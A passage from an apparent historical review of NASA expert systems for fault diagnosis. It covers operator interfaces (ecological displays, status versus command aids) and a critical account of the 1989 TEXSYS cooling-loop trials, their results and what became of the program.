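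Explanations can also make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it. Ye and Johnson (1995) showed auditors three kinds of explanation from a simulated expert system: a trace of its reasoning, a justification of the knowledge behind that reasoning, and an account of its problem-solving strategy. Justifications did the most to make the auditors accept the system's conclusions, which supports Clancey's view that people want the reason for a rule. But the experiment measured acceptance, which helps only when the conclusion is right.

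### Displaying the physics of the process

An interface can also help an operator check a diagnosis without displaying any of the program's reasoning. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen described this approach in 1992 and called it ecological interface design. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies how people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. In a process plant, physical constraints such as the conservation of mass and energy limit what people can do, and the interface should make these constraints visible.

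Vicente and Rasmussen were most concerned with faults that nobody had anticipated. No rule or procedure covers such a fault, but the laws of physics still apply. For instance, if more ammonia leaves a pipe than enters it, the amount inside must be falling. An operator who can see both flows can notice a discrepancy without having seen that fault before.

To decide what to display, the designer describes the equipment at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Rasmussen called this an abstraction hierarchy. Applied to the cooling loop, it might look like this:

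| Level | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the loop is keeping the equipment at the right temperature |
| Balances of mass and energy | Heat entering and leaving the loop; the amount of ammonia in it |
| General processes | Evaporation, pumping and condensation |
| Components | Pump speed, valve positions and individual sensors |
| Physical form | The location and layout of the parts |

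The levels are connected, so an operator who sees that less heat is leaving than entering can ask which process is failing, then which component could be responsible. HITEX's schematics and sensor table mainly covered components. HITEX could also plot heat loads, but the operator had to work out the heat balance from separate readings.

The pressure sensor shows what the method could add. Ammonia at 70 degrees Fahrenheit boils at about 130 psi, and at any lower pressure it cannot stay liquid for long. A graph of pressure against temperature could include the boiling curve. Normal readings of about 144 psi would lie just above the curve, on the liquid side, and the false reading of 50 psi far below it. The operator would see at once that either the ammonia was boiling in the supply line or the sensor was wrong, and could check the flow to decide which.

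Vicente and Rasmussen also recommended letting operators act directly on the display and matching each on-screen cue to one real constraint. People often respond to a familiar pattern without reasoning about it. If the pattern always corresponds to the same physical condition, this habit is much less likely to mislead them.

Researchers tested the method with DURESS, a simulated process in which a person uses pumps, valves and heaters to supply water from two reservoirs at set temperatures. In a study published in several papers from 1996 to 1998, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six people run it almost daily for six months. Three used a conventional display of the components, and three used an ecological display that added the mass and energy balances.

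In normal operation the two groups took about the same time on average, though people with the conventional display were occasionally much slower than usual. The ecological display helped more during faults, which its users generally detected sooner, diagnosed more accurately and compensated for faster.

With three people in each group, one unusually able or careless person could have affected these results a good deal. The researchers also found that the display helped people develop a deep understanding of the process only if they thought about what it showed. Those who learned to respond to surface patterns could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. This is a problem for the theory behind these interfaces, since showing operators the evidence does not ensure that they think about it.

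Vicente concluded in his own 2002 review that ecological displays improved performance on problems that required diagnosis or planning, but that nobody had yet tested them with professional operators in a full-scale simulator. Burns and colleagues reported such a test in 2008, using licensed nuclear operators and displays for the turbine side of a plant. The operators had better situation awareness with the ecological displays, mainly when detecting problems the plant's designers had not planned for. This result matches the method's predictions and is better evidence for industrial use than the DURESS results.

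An ecological display depends on sensors, however. To calculate an energy balance, a computer may have to combine several temperatures and flows, so one bad sensor can distort the whole display. In a 2004 study using a simulated milk pasteurizer, Reising and Sanderson found that the ecological display's advantage in diagnosing failures depended on having enough sensors. Engineers who want to add such a display to existing equipment may have to add sensors too, which would have been expensive on a spacecraft.

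In the DURESS experiments, people diagnosed the faults without an expert system's advice. The results suggest that a person with an ecological display would be better able to check such advice, but they don't show that a person who had already read a plausible diagnosis would check it.

### Making the program a team player

Ecological design concentrates on the equipment, but NASA also sponsored research on how the operator and the expert system could coordinate their work. In *Making intelligent systems team players* (1991), Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues evaluated intelligent fault-management systems within NASA and used them to develop guidance for designers. The team included researchers from Ohio State University and from Johnson Space Center, where TEXSYS had run two years earlier.

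A companion guide, also called *Making intelligent systems team players*, links design problems in such systems to their reliability as well as their usability. On the cooling loop, for example, if an interface lets an operator leave a procedure in the wrong mode without noticing, the combined system can fail even though every program runs correctly.

The main recommendation was to design the interaction and the expert system together, instead of adding an interface once the program worked. *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* (Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, 1992) proposed treating the user as one subsystem of a larger system. The designer would first work out what information the person and the program must exchange to coordinate their activities, and only then choose displays and controls.

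A clearer picture of a valve would not have kept TEXSYS from misdiagnosing an operator's deliberate action as a fault, because the program needed information from the operator. A designer who thinks only about screens is likely to overlook this need.

David Woods, one of the Ohio State researchers, and his colleague Scott Potter also criticized the message lists that many of these interfaces used to report faults. One failure can produce a burst of messages, and a list shows them in order of arrival, which may not be the order of cause and effect. Adjacent lines may describe events two seconds or twenty minutes apart. New messages push old ones off the screen. In 1991 Potter and Woods proposed placing events on a timeline, where an operator could see how long each condition had lasted and which events had happened together.

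In 2002, Klaus Christoffersen and Woods summarized much of this thinking in two requirements. The first, observability, means giving people feedback that lets them understand what an automated system is doing and where it is heading. Besides making the data available, a display should draw attention to changes, help people anticipate what will happen next, and let them spot anything abnormal at a glance. By this standard, HITEX provided a great deal of information, but the operator had to do much of the work of piecing together what was happening.

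Their second requirement, directability, means that a person can redirect the automated system as circumstances change without switching it off. TEXSYS partly met this requirement. An operator could set the parameters that governed how TEXSYS vented gas, turn off a suspect sensor, or choose which tasks to permit. But when TEXSYS wrongly diagnosed a fault from the effects of a setpoint change, the operator mostly had to veto the action, end the task or take the program off line. Glass describes no command for correcting the diagnosis itself, such as one to ignore signs of a blockage until the temperature had settled.

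The two requirements depend on each other. Operators who redirect TEXSYS without seeing its reasoning may interfere with a correct recovery. If they can see that it is working from the wrong explanation but can't redirect it, they can only let the mistake continue or shut the program down.

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that a system needs more collaborative skill as it becomes more intelligent. An operator can learn what to expect from a simple controller, which does the same thing every time, but a program that forms its own diagnoses and plans has to do more to keep people informed. In a later field guide for designers of control-center software at Johnson Space Center, Malin attributes the main design challenges to the innovation needed in the software, even though the systems usually have some intelligent features. Both views seem reasonable, since the information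 people need depends on what the software does, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence.

The comparison with a human team has limits, because a colleague usually notices when someone is confused and can be held responsible for a bad decision, and TEXSYS could do neither. The argument for observability and directability also rests largely on case studies of systems that lacked them. Such studies are a good way to find out what goes wrong in real control rooms, but they can't measure how much a better interface would help.

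### One-second glances at a failing engine

Palmer (1989), in *Display Interface Concepts for Automated Fault Diagnosis*, measured the effect of different displays. He worked at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia on software to monitor an aircraft and diagnose faults for its crew. Interviews with experienced pilots had shown that crews wanted to know which systems had failed or were affected by a failure, which were likely to fail next, and what the aircraft could still do.

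Palmer compared ways of displaying the condition of two jet engines. A pictograph was a drawing that looked like the engine, while a block diagram showed the fan, compressor, combustor and turbine as labeled boxes. Both used red for a failed part and amber for a partly failed one. Palmer also tested three displays of how a fault had spread. Two used four small pictures to show the engines at successive moments, one with pictographs and the other with block diagrams. The third listed components, failures and times.

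Twelve people took part, seven of them licensed pilots with flying experience ranging from 95 to more than 8,000 hours. Each person saw three examples of every format and answered written questions from memory after each one. They saw each status display for one second and each fault history for five seconds.

| What the display showed | Format | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Current status | Block diagrams | 88.1% |
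| Current status | Pictographs | 80.0% |
| Fault history | Pictographs | 79.5% |
| Fault history | Block diagrams | 66.7% |
| Fault history | Text | 56.4% |

For current status, the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. All twelve people preferred the pictographs, even though their average score was lower with them. Many admitted memorizing the pattern of colors during the one-second view and working out what it meant afterwards. Their preference was therefore a poor guide to their performance, which is a reason for caution when evaluating an interface by asking users whether they like it.

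Pictographs did better for fault histories. Their advantage was significant at the 0.5 percent level over text and at the 2 percent level over block diagrams. However, Palmer made three comparisons and reports no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, multiplying each probability by three, would leave the advantage over text significant but could raise the probability for block diagrams to 6 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit.

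Another weakness of the comparison with text is that only the pictures used color. Palmer's result therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from drawing the engine and how much from coloring the failed parts. Pilots also scored much lower than non-pilots on the text format. Palmer suggests that they may not have tried as hard because they disliked it so much.

Palmer claims in his summary that pictographs were easier to understand than the alternatives for both status and fault history, but his figures support this only for fault history. The report also concludes that such displays would help crews stay aware of their aircraft's condition, but nobody in the timed tests was flying an aircraft or doing any other task.

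The participants made comments that are useful for designing a live system. They liked it when a menu option lit up to show that a system's condition had changed. They strongly disliked a fault history that stopped updating while they were reading it, since an operator could miss a new failure while studying an old one. They also disliked having to start from the oldest page.

The study's main limitation as a test of whether a display helps people catch errors is that the diagnoses came from prepared files. Participants reported what the screen had shown and had no evidence for judging whether it was true, so someone could score 100 percent without noticing that a diagnosis was wrong. Palmer lists alternative diagnoses, their likelihood, and explanations of the program's reasoning as important issues that he did not study, and these are the most relevant to catching errors.

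### When the display is wrong

Later NASA work also focused mostly on helping crews understand faults quickly. On a spacecraft, one failure can trigger alarms in every system that depends on the failed part, so the crew has to work out the cause from a long list of effects. Around 2009, Hayashi and colleagues at Ames reported a comparison of two designs for future spacecraft. In one, people diagnosed faults from the alarms and displays with little help, while in the other, software diagnosed the faults for them. The researchers concluded from recordings of eye movements that the automation helped most by sparing people from reading text on cluttered, rapidly changing screens.

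*Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS)* (Spirkovska, Aaseng and colleagues, 2011) describes a NASA program that developed the idea further. The program uses a model to find the failed component, works out which other components the failure will affect, and displays both to astronauts and ground staff. This tells them what is likely to fail next, the second thing Palmer's pilots had wanted to know. NASA evaluated the software with a prototype space habitat during a field exercise in September 2011 and a test of more independent crew operations in June 2012. Exercises like these can show whether a crew can use the displays alongside its other work, but experimenters would have to introduce a wrong diagnosis deliberately to find out whether the crew would notice it.

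Sarter and Schroeder did this in 2001 with an aid for pilots whose aircraft was collecting ice. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they require different responses. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond, but both displays were sometimes wrong.

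Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots with none, and the harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays wherever an aid might be unreliable. The results directly support the designers' belief that people can catch more errors when they see the state of the equipment rather than only an instruction. But the status display gave only partial protection, because pilots still did worse with a wrong one than with no aid.

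One reason is that the status display showed the aid's own estimate of where the ice was, so a pilot could not use it as an independent check on the aid's advice. HITEX was better in this respect, because the readings on its color screen came from the controller's sensors through TDAS and did not depend on TEXSYS's diagnosis. An operator could use them to show that the program was wrong, if the sensors were working and the right plot was open.

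## How did one such system perform on real hardware?

TEXSYS ran on the Johnson cooling loop for seven weeks in the summer of 1989. Glass, who worked with its developers at Ames, edited a short overview of the trials and a much longer test report by Johnson's thermal engineers. Both present the project as a success, but the test report's daily log lists many more failures than a reader of the overview would expect.

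Before the demonstration, Dominick and colleagues had described a plan close to an experiment, in which TEXSYS would run the loop normally and engineers would then inject any one of ten component faults at random. The team would measure the program's speed, compare its diagnoses with the written procedures, and observe how it handled unplanned failures. Thermal engineers would give their opinions of the displays.

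The trials were less strict than this. The staff scheduled each fault, followed a written procedure to produce it, and often prepared both the loop and the program beforehand. Glass describes no faults injected at random.

### From recorded data to live ammonia

Johnson's engineers first reviewed the rules on paper. They then fed TEXSYS sensor readings from October 1988, when they had run the loop and induced faults without an expert system. This stage lasted 14 weeks according to the test report and six according to the overview. The programmers could repeat a fault as often as they liked without risking the hardware, but they could test only TEXSYS's diagnoses, not its recoveries, because the recorded readings could not change in response to its commands. If TEXSYS reopened a blocked valve, for example, the recorded flow would stay low.

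Live testing began on July 12, when the staff started filling the loop with about 89 pounds of ammonia. A sensor then showed the accumulator as full, so either the sensor was faulty or the loop held too much ammonia. TEXSYS reported both problems, and the excess ammonia turned out to be the cause. TEXSYS also falsely reported an abnormal evaporator flow because the programmers had set an unrealistic threshold.

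The team spent much of the next six weeks adjusting such thresholds. On July 26 TEXSYS reported blocked evaporators several times when nothing was blocked, so the team changed the limits until the program could run for an hour without a false alarm. On August 4 it missed a simulated blockage. Closing the valve had reduced the total flow from 1.4 to 1.1 gallons a minute, but the rule required a drop to 0.9. By August 14 a flow of 1.1 triggered the rule, and TEXSYS diagnosed the blockage.

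This is a normal way to tune an alarm, but the team fitted the rule to the same artificial fault it would use in the demonstration. Success on that fault is weak evidence that the rule would detect a partial blockage, which might reduce the flow by less.

The choice of faults also favored the program. Glass counts 38 known component faults, of which the team used ten. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, gives the total as 34 and reports that thermal engineers picked the ten as the most interesting or representative. In the test report, however, Glass says the team chose the demonstration faults partly by how well TEXSYS had handled them during playback. Visiting managers would see only three: a failed pressure sensor, a blocked evaporator and a failed pump motor. Glass says the list was shortened mainly for lack of time. The team rehearsed for the managers' visit on six working days between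 August 16 and 23.

The formal demonstration ran from August 28 to September 1. According to the log, the programmers were still repairing the software on the first two days, although Glass writes in the overview that they froze it before the demonstration. The results from those two days therefore come from a slightly different program than the later results.

### What "seventeen faults" meant

In the overview, Glass claims that TEXSYS noticed and reacted to all of the "required seventeen" faults. Hill and Faltisco, who worked on a successor to TEXSYS at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, repeat the number in *Intelligent Fault Management for the Space Station Active Thermal Control System*.

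The total of seventeen combines ten component faults with the seven system-level faults they produced. A component fault is a cause, such as a blocked evaporator, and a system-level fault is its effect on the whole loop, such as low total flow. One closed valve could therefore count twice. TEXSYS was supposed to detect both kinds of fault, so the count is defensible, but it does not mean the program diagnosed seventeen different failures.

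TEXSYS reported each of the seventeen faults at least once over the seven weeks, but did not report all of them during the demonstration week. One system-level fault occurs when the ammonia returning from the condensers is no longer cold enough. The engineers tried to produce it by warming the coolant, but they lost control of the loop on August 28 and ran out of time on September 1. TEXSYS had reported this fault in July.

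The table tallies results from the demonstration week, using the descriptions in the test report. A diagnosis counts as correct only if TEXSYS named the component fault.

| Component fault | Trials | Correct diagnoses | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor failure | 3 | 3 | |
| Accumulator sensor failure | 1 | 1 | |
| Blocked evaporator | 7 | 5 | One diagnosis came too late |
| Pump motor failure | 2 | 2 | One shutdown took eight minutes |
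| Regulating valve failure | 2 | 1 | TEXSYS blamed the valve's actuator the first time |
| Regulating valve actuator failure | 2 | 1 | The first time, TEXSYS warned only that the valve had not moved |
| High coolant temperature | 2 | 2 | The system-level fault never appeared |
| Excessive heat on one evaporator | 1 | 1 | |
| Slow leak | 1 | 1 | TEXSYS gave false leak alarms on three other days |
| Gas buildup | 0 | – | TEXSYS reported gas after the staff refilled the loop |

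TEXSYS was right in 17 of 21 trials, or 81 percent. A third of the trials used the same fault, and the team had practiced most of the trials for weeks, so this figure doesn't estimate how often TEXSYS would be right about a new failure. Nobody deliberately tested the other 28 known component faults. Glass reports that when one of them occurred by accident, TEXSYS still identified the system-level fault, which would tell the operator what was wrong with the loop but not the cause.

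### Seven blocked evaporators

The team used two methods to simulate a blocked evaporator. In five trials they closed its inlet valve and stopped the controller from reporting the change, so TEXSYS believed that the valve was still open. In the other two they closed a manual valve at the outlet, which TEXSYS could not operate. TEXSYS noticed the low total flow every time, but the rest of its response varied:

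1. On August 28, with the inlet closed, TEXSYS diagnosed the blockage and sent all the expected messages, but did not reopen the valve.
2. In a repeat that day, it diagnosed a more severe blockage and told the operator to remove the heat. At this level of severity, it was not supposed to try the valve.
3. On August 29 it diagnosed the blockage, reopened the inlet valve and restored the flow.
4. On August 31, with the outlet closed, it missed the blockage because the necessary calculations were not running. The staff took it off line to clear the model.
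5. In a second trial with the outlet closed, it made the right diagnosis so slowly that readings passed the controller's alarm limits and the staff began to recover by hand.
6. Later that day, with the inlet closed, it missed the blockage because the model still listed the valve as abnormal from an earlier trial.
7. On September 1, in front of Space Station staff, it again diagnosed a severe blockage.

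The planned remedy in trials 1, 3 and 6 was to reopen the inlet valve, and TEXSYS did so once. Reopening the valve could not have helped in trials 4 and 5, because the obstruction was at the outlet.

In trial 5, the fixed alarm limits, which TEXSYS was meant to improve on, prompted action first. The staff also knew a blockage was coming, so their quick response does not show how an unwarned operator would have performed.

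Glass calls the missed reset in trial 6 an operator error. Repeated testing made the error more likely, but it could also happen in normal service, because after a technician repairs a valve, somebody has to tell the program that the valve works again.

### Eight minutes to make the loop safe

In the pump-failure trial on August 31, TEXSYS made the right diagnosis but acted on it too slowly. An engineer simulated the failure by switching off the pump at the manual panel. When the pump's power fell below 100 watts, TEXSYS started its emergency shutdown procedure. It also diagnosed a motor failure, because the supply voltage and frequency had been normal but the pump's speed was now very low.

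The staff had accidentally left this procedure's steps set to require confirmation, so TEXSYS waited for the operator's approval. Making the loop safe took eight minutes.

During the delay, the valve that isolates the accumulator stayed open, and ammonia entered the side meant for vapor, which made the next startup harder. The engineers' written procedure called for turning off the heaters unless the pump could restart within two or three minutes.

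In earlier tests without confirmations, the accumulator valve had closed between 45 seconds and two minutes after the pump stopped. Shutting down the heaters could take much longer. It added eight minutes in a rehearsal on August 16, and the team decided that observers would not want to watch it. Glass complains specifically that the accumulator valve stayed open too long on August 31, so the eight minutes probably refer to that valve and not to the whole shutdown.

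The team had already seen this problem in a rehearsal on August 17, when confirmations were still on and the accumulator valve closed more than four minutes later than an immediate shutdown required. The setting was wrong again two weeks later, but when the engineers repeated the trial on September 1, TEXSYS completed the shutdown without this delay.

Slow communication may have added to the eight minutes, because requests and answers had to travel between TEXSYS and HITEX. The log does not record how often TEXSYS requested approval or how long the operator took to reply, so there is no way to tell how much of the delay came from the operator and how much from the computers.

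### A fault that took several minutes to diagnose

Johnson's engineers found that TEXSYS reported faulty sensors quickly and handled simple faults consistently. It usually resolved only part of a more complicated problem, such as a failure of the regulating valve that set the loop's temperature.

The engineers simulated this failure by closing a small valve in the line that controlled the regulating valve, which made the regulating valve fail open. When the loop's temperature had drifted more than 3 degrees Fahrenheit from the setpoint, TEXSYS flagged the regulating valve as a possible cause and tested it by commanding a setpoint 10 degrees higher. If the temperature did not respond, the valve had failed, and TEXSYS then checked how. A low flow from the condensers and a rising temperature would mean that the valve was stuck closed, while repeated recent faults would suggest that it was sticking.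 To check whether it was stuck open, TEXSYS prompted the operator to warm the coolant and looked for the same change in the loop.

Each step required the program to act, wait and read the result, which gave it many chances to fail. On August 10 the update cycles were so long that TEXSYS could not detect that the valve had moved after its command. On August 15 a ten-minute wait in the procedure may have caused it to miss the loop's response. Broken links between the computers ended other attempts.

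On August 24 the team tried this fault eight times, and TEXSYS completed the diagnosis once, on the sixth attempt. In the demonstration week it failed on the first try and succeeded on the second, after the staff had cleared its memory. The overview's claim that TEXSYS handled the fault is true in the sense that it succeeded at least once, but an operator could not use that claim to judge how much to rely on the next diagnosis.

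### Leaks, gas and a burned-out valve

The test for a slow leak also took several attempts. The staff released about 12.5 pounds of ammonia on July 21 and 17 pounds on August 25, and TEXSYS missed both losses. Later on August 25 it detected a loss of 12.8 pounds. On August 31 the staff released 8.4 pounds in 12 minutes, and TEXSYS diagnosed the leak. This release was almost a tenth of the loop's ammonia, so the test does not show that TEXSYS could find a leak that would be considered slow on a space station.

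On August 29, ammonia began to leak onto the floor from a sight glass, a small window in the piping, and the staff shut down the loop by hand. The log contains no leak alarm from TEXSYS, whose leak rule applied only when the loop was steady. The staff were raising the setpoint at the time. TEXSYS gave false leak alarms on August 28 because the loop was overheating, on August 29 during a blockage trial, and on August 30 because of spikes in a sensor reading.

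Glass gives a better example of an unplanned fault. An electrically operated valve short-circuited, and TEXSYS detected the problem because heat from the valve made nearby temperature readings disagree. This may be the condenser valve that failed on August 29, but according to the log, that failure was discovered through the valve's excessive electric current, and there is no mention of a diagnosis by TEXSYS.

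TEXSYS's requests to vent gas are the hardest to judge. When the loop was cooling to a lower setpoint, TEXSYS flagged possible trapped gas if the temperature stopped falling and the pressure difference across the loop was very low. Both conditions could also occur briefly during an ordinary setpoint change. The operators considered many of the requests a nuisance and vetoed them or marked them as complete without venting.

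The vetoes may sometimes have been wrong. On August 29 an operator marked a request as complete, and the loop reached 35 degrees but did not stay there. The pressure difference remained low, as it would with trapped gas. However, the condenser valve had failed that morning and cut the loop's cooling capacity from 25 kilowatts to about 12, which could also explain the trouble. The next day TEXSYS reported gas again. The staff vented 4.9 pounds of ammonia, but the loop still cooled only to 40 degrees. Nobody measured the gas independently, so the log is not enough to determine which vetoes were right.

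A correct diagnosis of gas did not guarantee recovery. On August 4 the engineers injected helium, and TEXSYS detected it when the pressure difference had fallen from 6.7 to about 2.7 pounds per square inch. The staff allowed 24 short vents, 22 of them through TEXSYS, but these had no effect. Longer vents did not help either, and the test manager gave up and raised the setpoint.

### Startup and the engineers' verdict

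Glass writes in the overview that TEXSYS performed all normal operations successfully, but Johnson's engineers rated startup only partially successful. Of ten attempts in the demonstration week, they judged three smooth, a fourth satisfactory except for the timing of the valves, and three unsatisfactory. The remaining three ended early, one because the condenser valve failed, one because too little ammonia reached the pump's bearings, and one because TEXSYS turned off the pump. Tech Briefs gives the response time needed during startup as 15 seconds, but TEXSYS typically took two or three times as long.

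The engineers found HITEX's information reliable and its tree of current tasks useful, but the display was slow. Turning off the tree to speed up the display deprived the operator of that information. The computer sometimes failed to respond to mouse commands, and the operator had to restart the software that handled them. The engineers also asked for explanations an operator could understand. Glass gives no ratings and does not say how many people contributed opinions, so the evaluation is more anecdotal than quantitative.

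The engineers wanted shorter cycles, more dependable software and less time off line in an operational version. According to the test report, TEXSYS typically had to go off line once or twice a day for about an hour while staff cleared its memory.

TEXSYS had one clear practical advantage, which was how quickly it could be changed. When the staff replaced a broken valve with a length of pipe, the programmers updated the model and had TEXSYS running again in about twenty minutes. The thermal engineers estimated that the same change to the conventional controller's FORTRAN software would have taken at least four days. Even if that estimate was well off, TEXSYS would still have been faster to change.

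### No comparison group

Johnson's engineers concluded that TEXSYS improved on the conventional controller because it could diagnose faults and analyze trends. That result was almost guaranteed by the systems' designs, since the controller did neither. In practice, the alternative to TEXSYS was a thermal engineer watching the controller's displays.

The project could have tested that alternative, because the engineers worked through the operating and fault procedures by hand before they let TEXSYS attempt them. They could have timed colleagues who did not know which fault was coming, repeated the same faults with TEXSYS, and compared the two, but Glass reports no such times.

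The people running the trials also had a stake in the outcome. The developers operated and repaired their own program, and Johnson's engineers, although less attached to it, were partners in the project. *TEXSYS* (Bull, 1990) called the system a major achievement in advanced automation, and Bull had helped write the paper that described the project before its demonstration. The main protection against bias is the log, in which the engineers freely recorded failures, including their own mistakes.

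Testing on hardware also limited the choice of faults, because some would have damaged the loop. Hill and Faltisco concluded that engineers need a safe and inexpensive way to test every possible fault. They expected a detailed simulation to give thermal engineers more confidence in the software than earlier testing could.

### Why the engineers stopped watching

The thermal engineers at first had what Glass calls "significant mistrust" of artificial intelligence, and they had to approve every control action. By the end of operational testing, only venting gas and turning off the pump still needed permission.

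After about a month of live testing, they were comfortable not watching the telemetry displays while TEXSYS was running. They talked informally or went to the bathroom, leaving one operator at HITEX and a technician beside the switch that could stop the loop.

The engineers may have had good reason to trust TEXSYS. They had watched it run their equipment for weeks, and they extended its authority one task at a time. They did not leave the loop unattended, and the automatic shutdown did not depend on TEXSYS. During the demonstration week, they still overruled TEXSYS and took over when it was slow.

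It may also have been early complacency. A month into testing, in mid-August, some update cycles lasted five or six minutes and TEXSYS was still failing most of its regulating-valve trials. The displays the engineers stopped watching received their data from the controller, so they could have shown that TEXSYS was wrong. Overruling the program was not always good judgment either. On August 28, as described earlier, the operator vetoed an emergency shutdown that the staff soon had to carry out by hand.

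In the complacency experiments described earlier, people missed more failures when the automatic system's reliability stayed constant, but it is unclear how this applies to TEXSYS. Its uneven performance may have kept the engineers alert, at least during startup and fault trials. During the hours of steady operation between trials, it reported little, which was closer to the conditions in which people stop checking.

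To tell the two explanations apart, the team would have needed to record when the engineers looked at the displays, what TEXSYS was doing at the time, and how quickly they noticed its mistakes. If the engineers' confidence was earned, they should have watched less only during tasks that TEXSYS did well, and caught its errors about as fast in late August as in July. Complacent engineers would also have watched less during tasks it did unreliably, and taken longer to notice errors.

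The strongest test would have been to disable one of the program's diagnoses without telling the engineers, inject the corresponding fault during a quiet period, and time their response. A second group with only the controller's displays could have faced the same fault. The scheduled trials cannot substitute for this test because everyone in the room was expecting a fault. The account of the engineers looking away comes from the overview, which gives no times or numbers, and not from the engineers' own log.

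## What became of these systems?

In the project's final report, published three years after the demonstration, Glass wrote that it was too soon to say whether TEXSYS would lead to a diagnostic system in space. TEXSYS itself could not fly because Space Station Freedom's onboard computers could not run it. By the end of testing, it had 340 rules, 146 tasks and a model with more than 3,400 entries, and most of the software was in Lisp.

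### Eighty kilobytes

McDonnell Douglas, the contractor for the station's thermal control system, began a successor. Glass describes it as software in Ada, a programming language developed for the US Department of Defense, running on Intel 80386 processors like those planned for the station. But Hill and Faltisco, who worked on it, say they wrote the rules in CLIPS and the calculations in C, and used Ada for the database that would connect the program to a simulation of the cooling system.

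Congress then ordered NASA to restructure the station program. For its first years, the station would have only two 80386 processors, with about 80 kilobytes of memory for all the software that monitored and controlled the cooling system. TEXSYS had needed several megabytes, and even three megabytes would have been nearly 40 times the memory available.

The engineers decided that software on the station would handle only the faults that needed an immediate response, and computers on the ground would handle the rest. The onboard software would probably use a table with a row for each fault and a column for each sensor. When a reading went outside its limits, the software would look for the row that matched the current readings and carry out the recovery listed for that fault.

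A table of this kind is small and fast, and Hill and Faltisco thought it suited the onboard computers. But it can find only the faults that somebody has entered, and one broken sensor makes every row that uses it unreliable. It also needs new rows whenever the equipment changes. The Johnson loop had 38 known component faults and five evaporators. If each fault needed a separate row for every combination of evaporators switched on or off, the table would have 38 × 2⁵ = 1,216 rows.

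The ground program was meant to avoid these problems by trying quick methods before slow ones:

1. It notices that a sensor has passed an alarm limit.
2. It checks a short table of potentially catastrophic failures.
3. If only one sensor looks suspect, it uses a model of the loop to calculate what that sensor should read, and so decides whether the sensor has failed.
4. If the alarm is genuine, it tries to match the readings to a known fault using rules.
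5. If no rule settles the matter, it searches the model for a failed component.

In the last step, the program lists the failures that could cause each symptom and keeps those that appear on every list. For example, if a blockage, a leak or a weak pump could cause a low flow, and a blockage or excess heat could cause a hot evaporator, only the blockage could cause both. The program then simulates that failure and compares the result with the other readings. This method avoids the many hypothetical worlds that slowed TEXSYS, but it assumes that only one component has failed.

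Hill and Faltisco hoped to move the program onto the station in stages, probably starting with the rules, as more memory became available. By 1992 the project had a new name and, according to Morris and colleagues, was using the commercial tool G2. *Implementing a real time reasoning system for robust diagnosis* (1993) still describes it as work in progress. All these papers appeared more than five years before the first part of the station reached orbit, so they cannot show whether NASA ever used the program.

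### What controls the station's cooling

After a further redesign, Freedom became the International Space Station. Its cooling loop uses a hierarchy of conventional control computers. *Computer Control of an External Active Thermal Control System* (Badzey and Nuanes, 1995) describes how they carry out an operator's command. The top computer checks that the command is valid, then starts the right sequence by sending separate commands to the computers below, which operate the pumps, valves and radiators.

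The software also had to detect failures and restore the system's functions. *Automation of Space Station Thermal Control Systems* (Thurman, 1996) likewise describes highly automated systems that rely on onboard software to detect, isolate and recover from faults. The station's conventional software therefore provided part of what TEXSYS had promised. It did not have to explain each fault, since a controller can often restore cooling by switching to a backup without diagnosing why the first unit failed.

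The equipment had changed too. The ammonia in the loop that flew stays liquid throughout, so the loop lacks the evaporators, rotary pump and back-pressure valve that many of TEXSYS's rules described. One argument for using rules on the two-phase loop had been the lack of a workable simulation. That argument was much weaker for the all-liquid loop, which is easier to represent with ordinary equations.

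### How much did the hardware matter?

TEXSYS could not move to the station because it depended on Lisp machines, but that does not explain the fate of expert systems in general. The CLEAR team had already rewritten its Lisp prototype in C for personal computers, and TEXSYS's successor also ran on ordinary processors. Memory was the more lasting obstacle on the station, because a large set of rules would not have fitted into 80 kilobytes in any language.

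Moving an expert system to the ground gave it access to computers with plenty of memory, but did not guarantee its funding. NASA's Advanced Technology Advisory Committee reported that space station funds would not support automation in the station's control center, though by early 1992 it was describing revised plans.

### Keeping the rules current

The best-known example of how much effort rules take to maintain is XCON, the system Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company planned to rewrite it in a new rule language.

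TEXSYS is a counterexample. When Johnson's staff replaced a broken valve with a length of pipe, updating TEXSYS took about twenty minutes, while the same change to the conventional controller was estimated to take four days. The change was easy in TEXSYS because the valve was a separate object in the model. The programmers deleted it and left the rules for recognizing faults unchanged.

The same design had helped when NASA kept changing the test equipment. The first prototypes modeled a cooling system planned by Grumman. The team then switched to a smaller Grumman loop, to the loop at Ames, and finally, in the spring of 1988, to the Boeing loop at Johnson because the Grumman hardware was late. Each time, the programmers added any new component types to their library and reused the rules that applied to all such loops.

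The comparison between twenty minutes and four days is still somewhat unfair to the conventional software. Elsewhere Glass says the TEXSYS edit took five minutes, which probably leaves out the restart, and that the days needed for the controller included debugging. The twenty minutes did not include a full retest of TEXSYS. Removing a valve is also easier than correcting the program's knowledge of valves. After TEXSYS missed a blocked evaporator on August 4, it did not diagnose one until ten days later.

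A model of components therefore made changes to the equipment's layout easier to handle, but it helped much less with rules that depended on thresholds and experience. XCON's engineers had a harder problem because new products kept changing the knowledge itself.

### Why rules were hard to verify

Engineers verify a program by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. Chris Culbert, Gary Riley and Robert Savely, of Johnson Space Center's artificial intelligence section, explained why expert systems often got neither check. Their paper is in the proceedings of the *Third Conference on Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*, compiled by Denton, Freeman and Vereen (1987).

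They blamed the way people developed expert systems more than the rules. A project often began with a request such as "We want a program to do just what Charlie does". The developers interviewed Charlie, built a prototype and revised it until it seemed to work. If they never wrote down what the program had to do, testers had no standard to judge it against.

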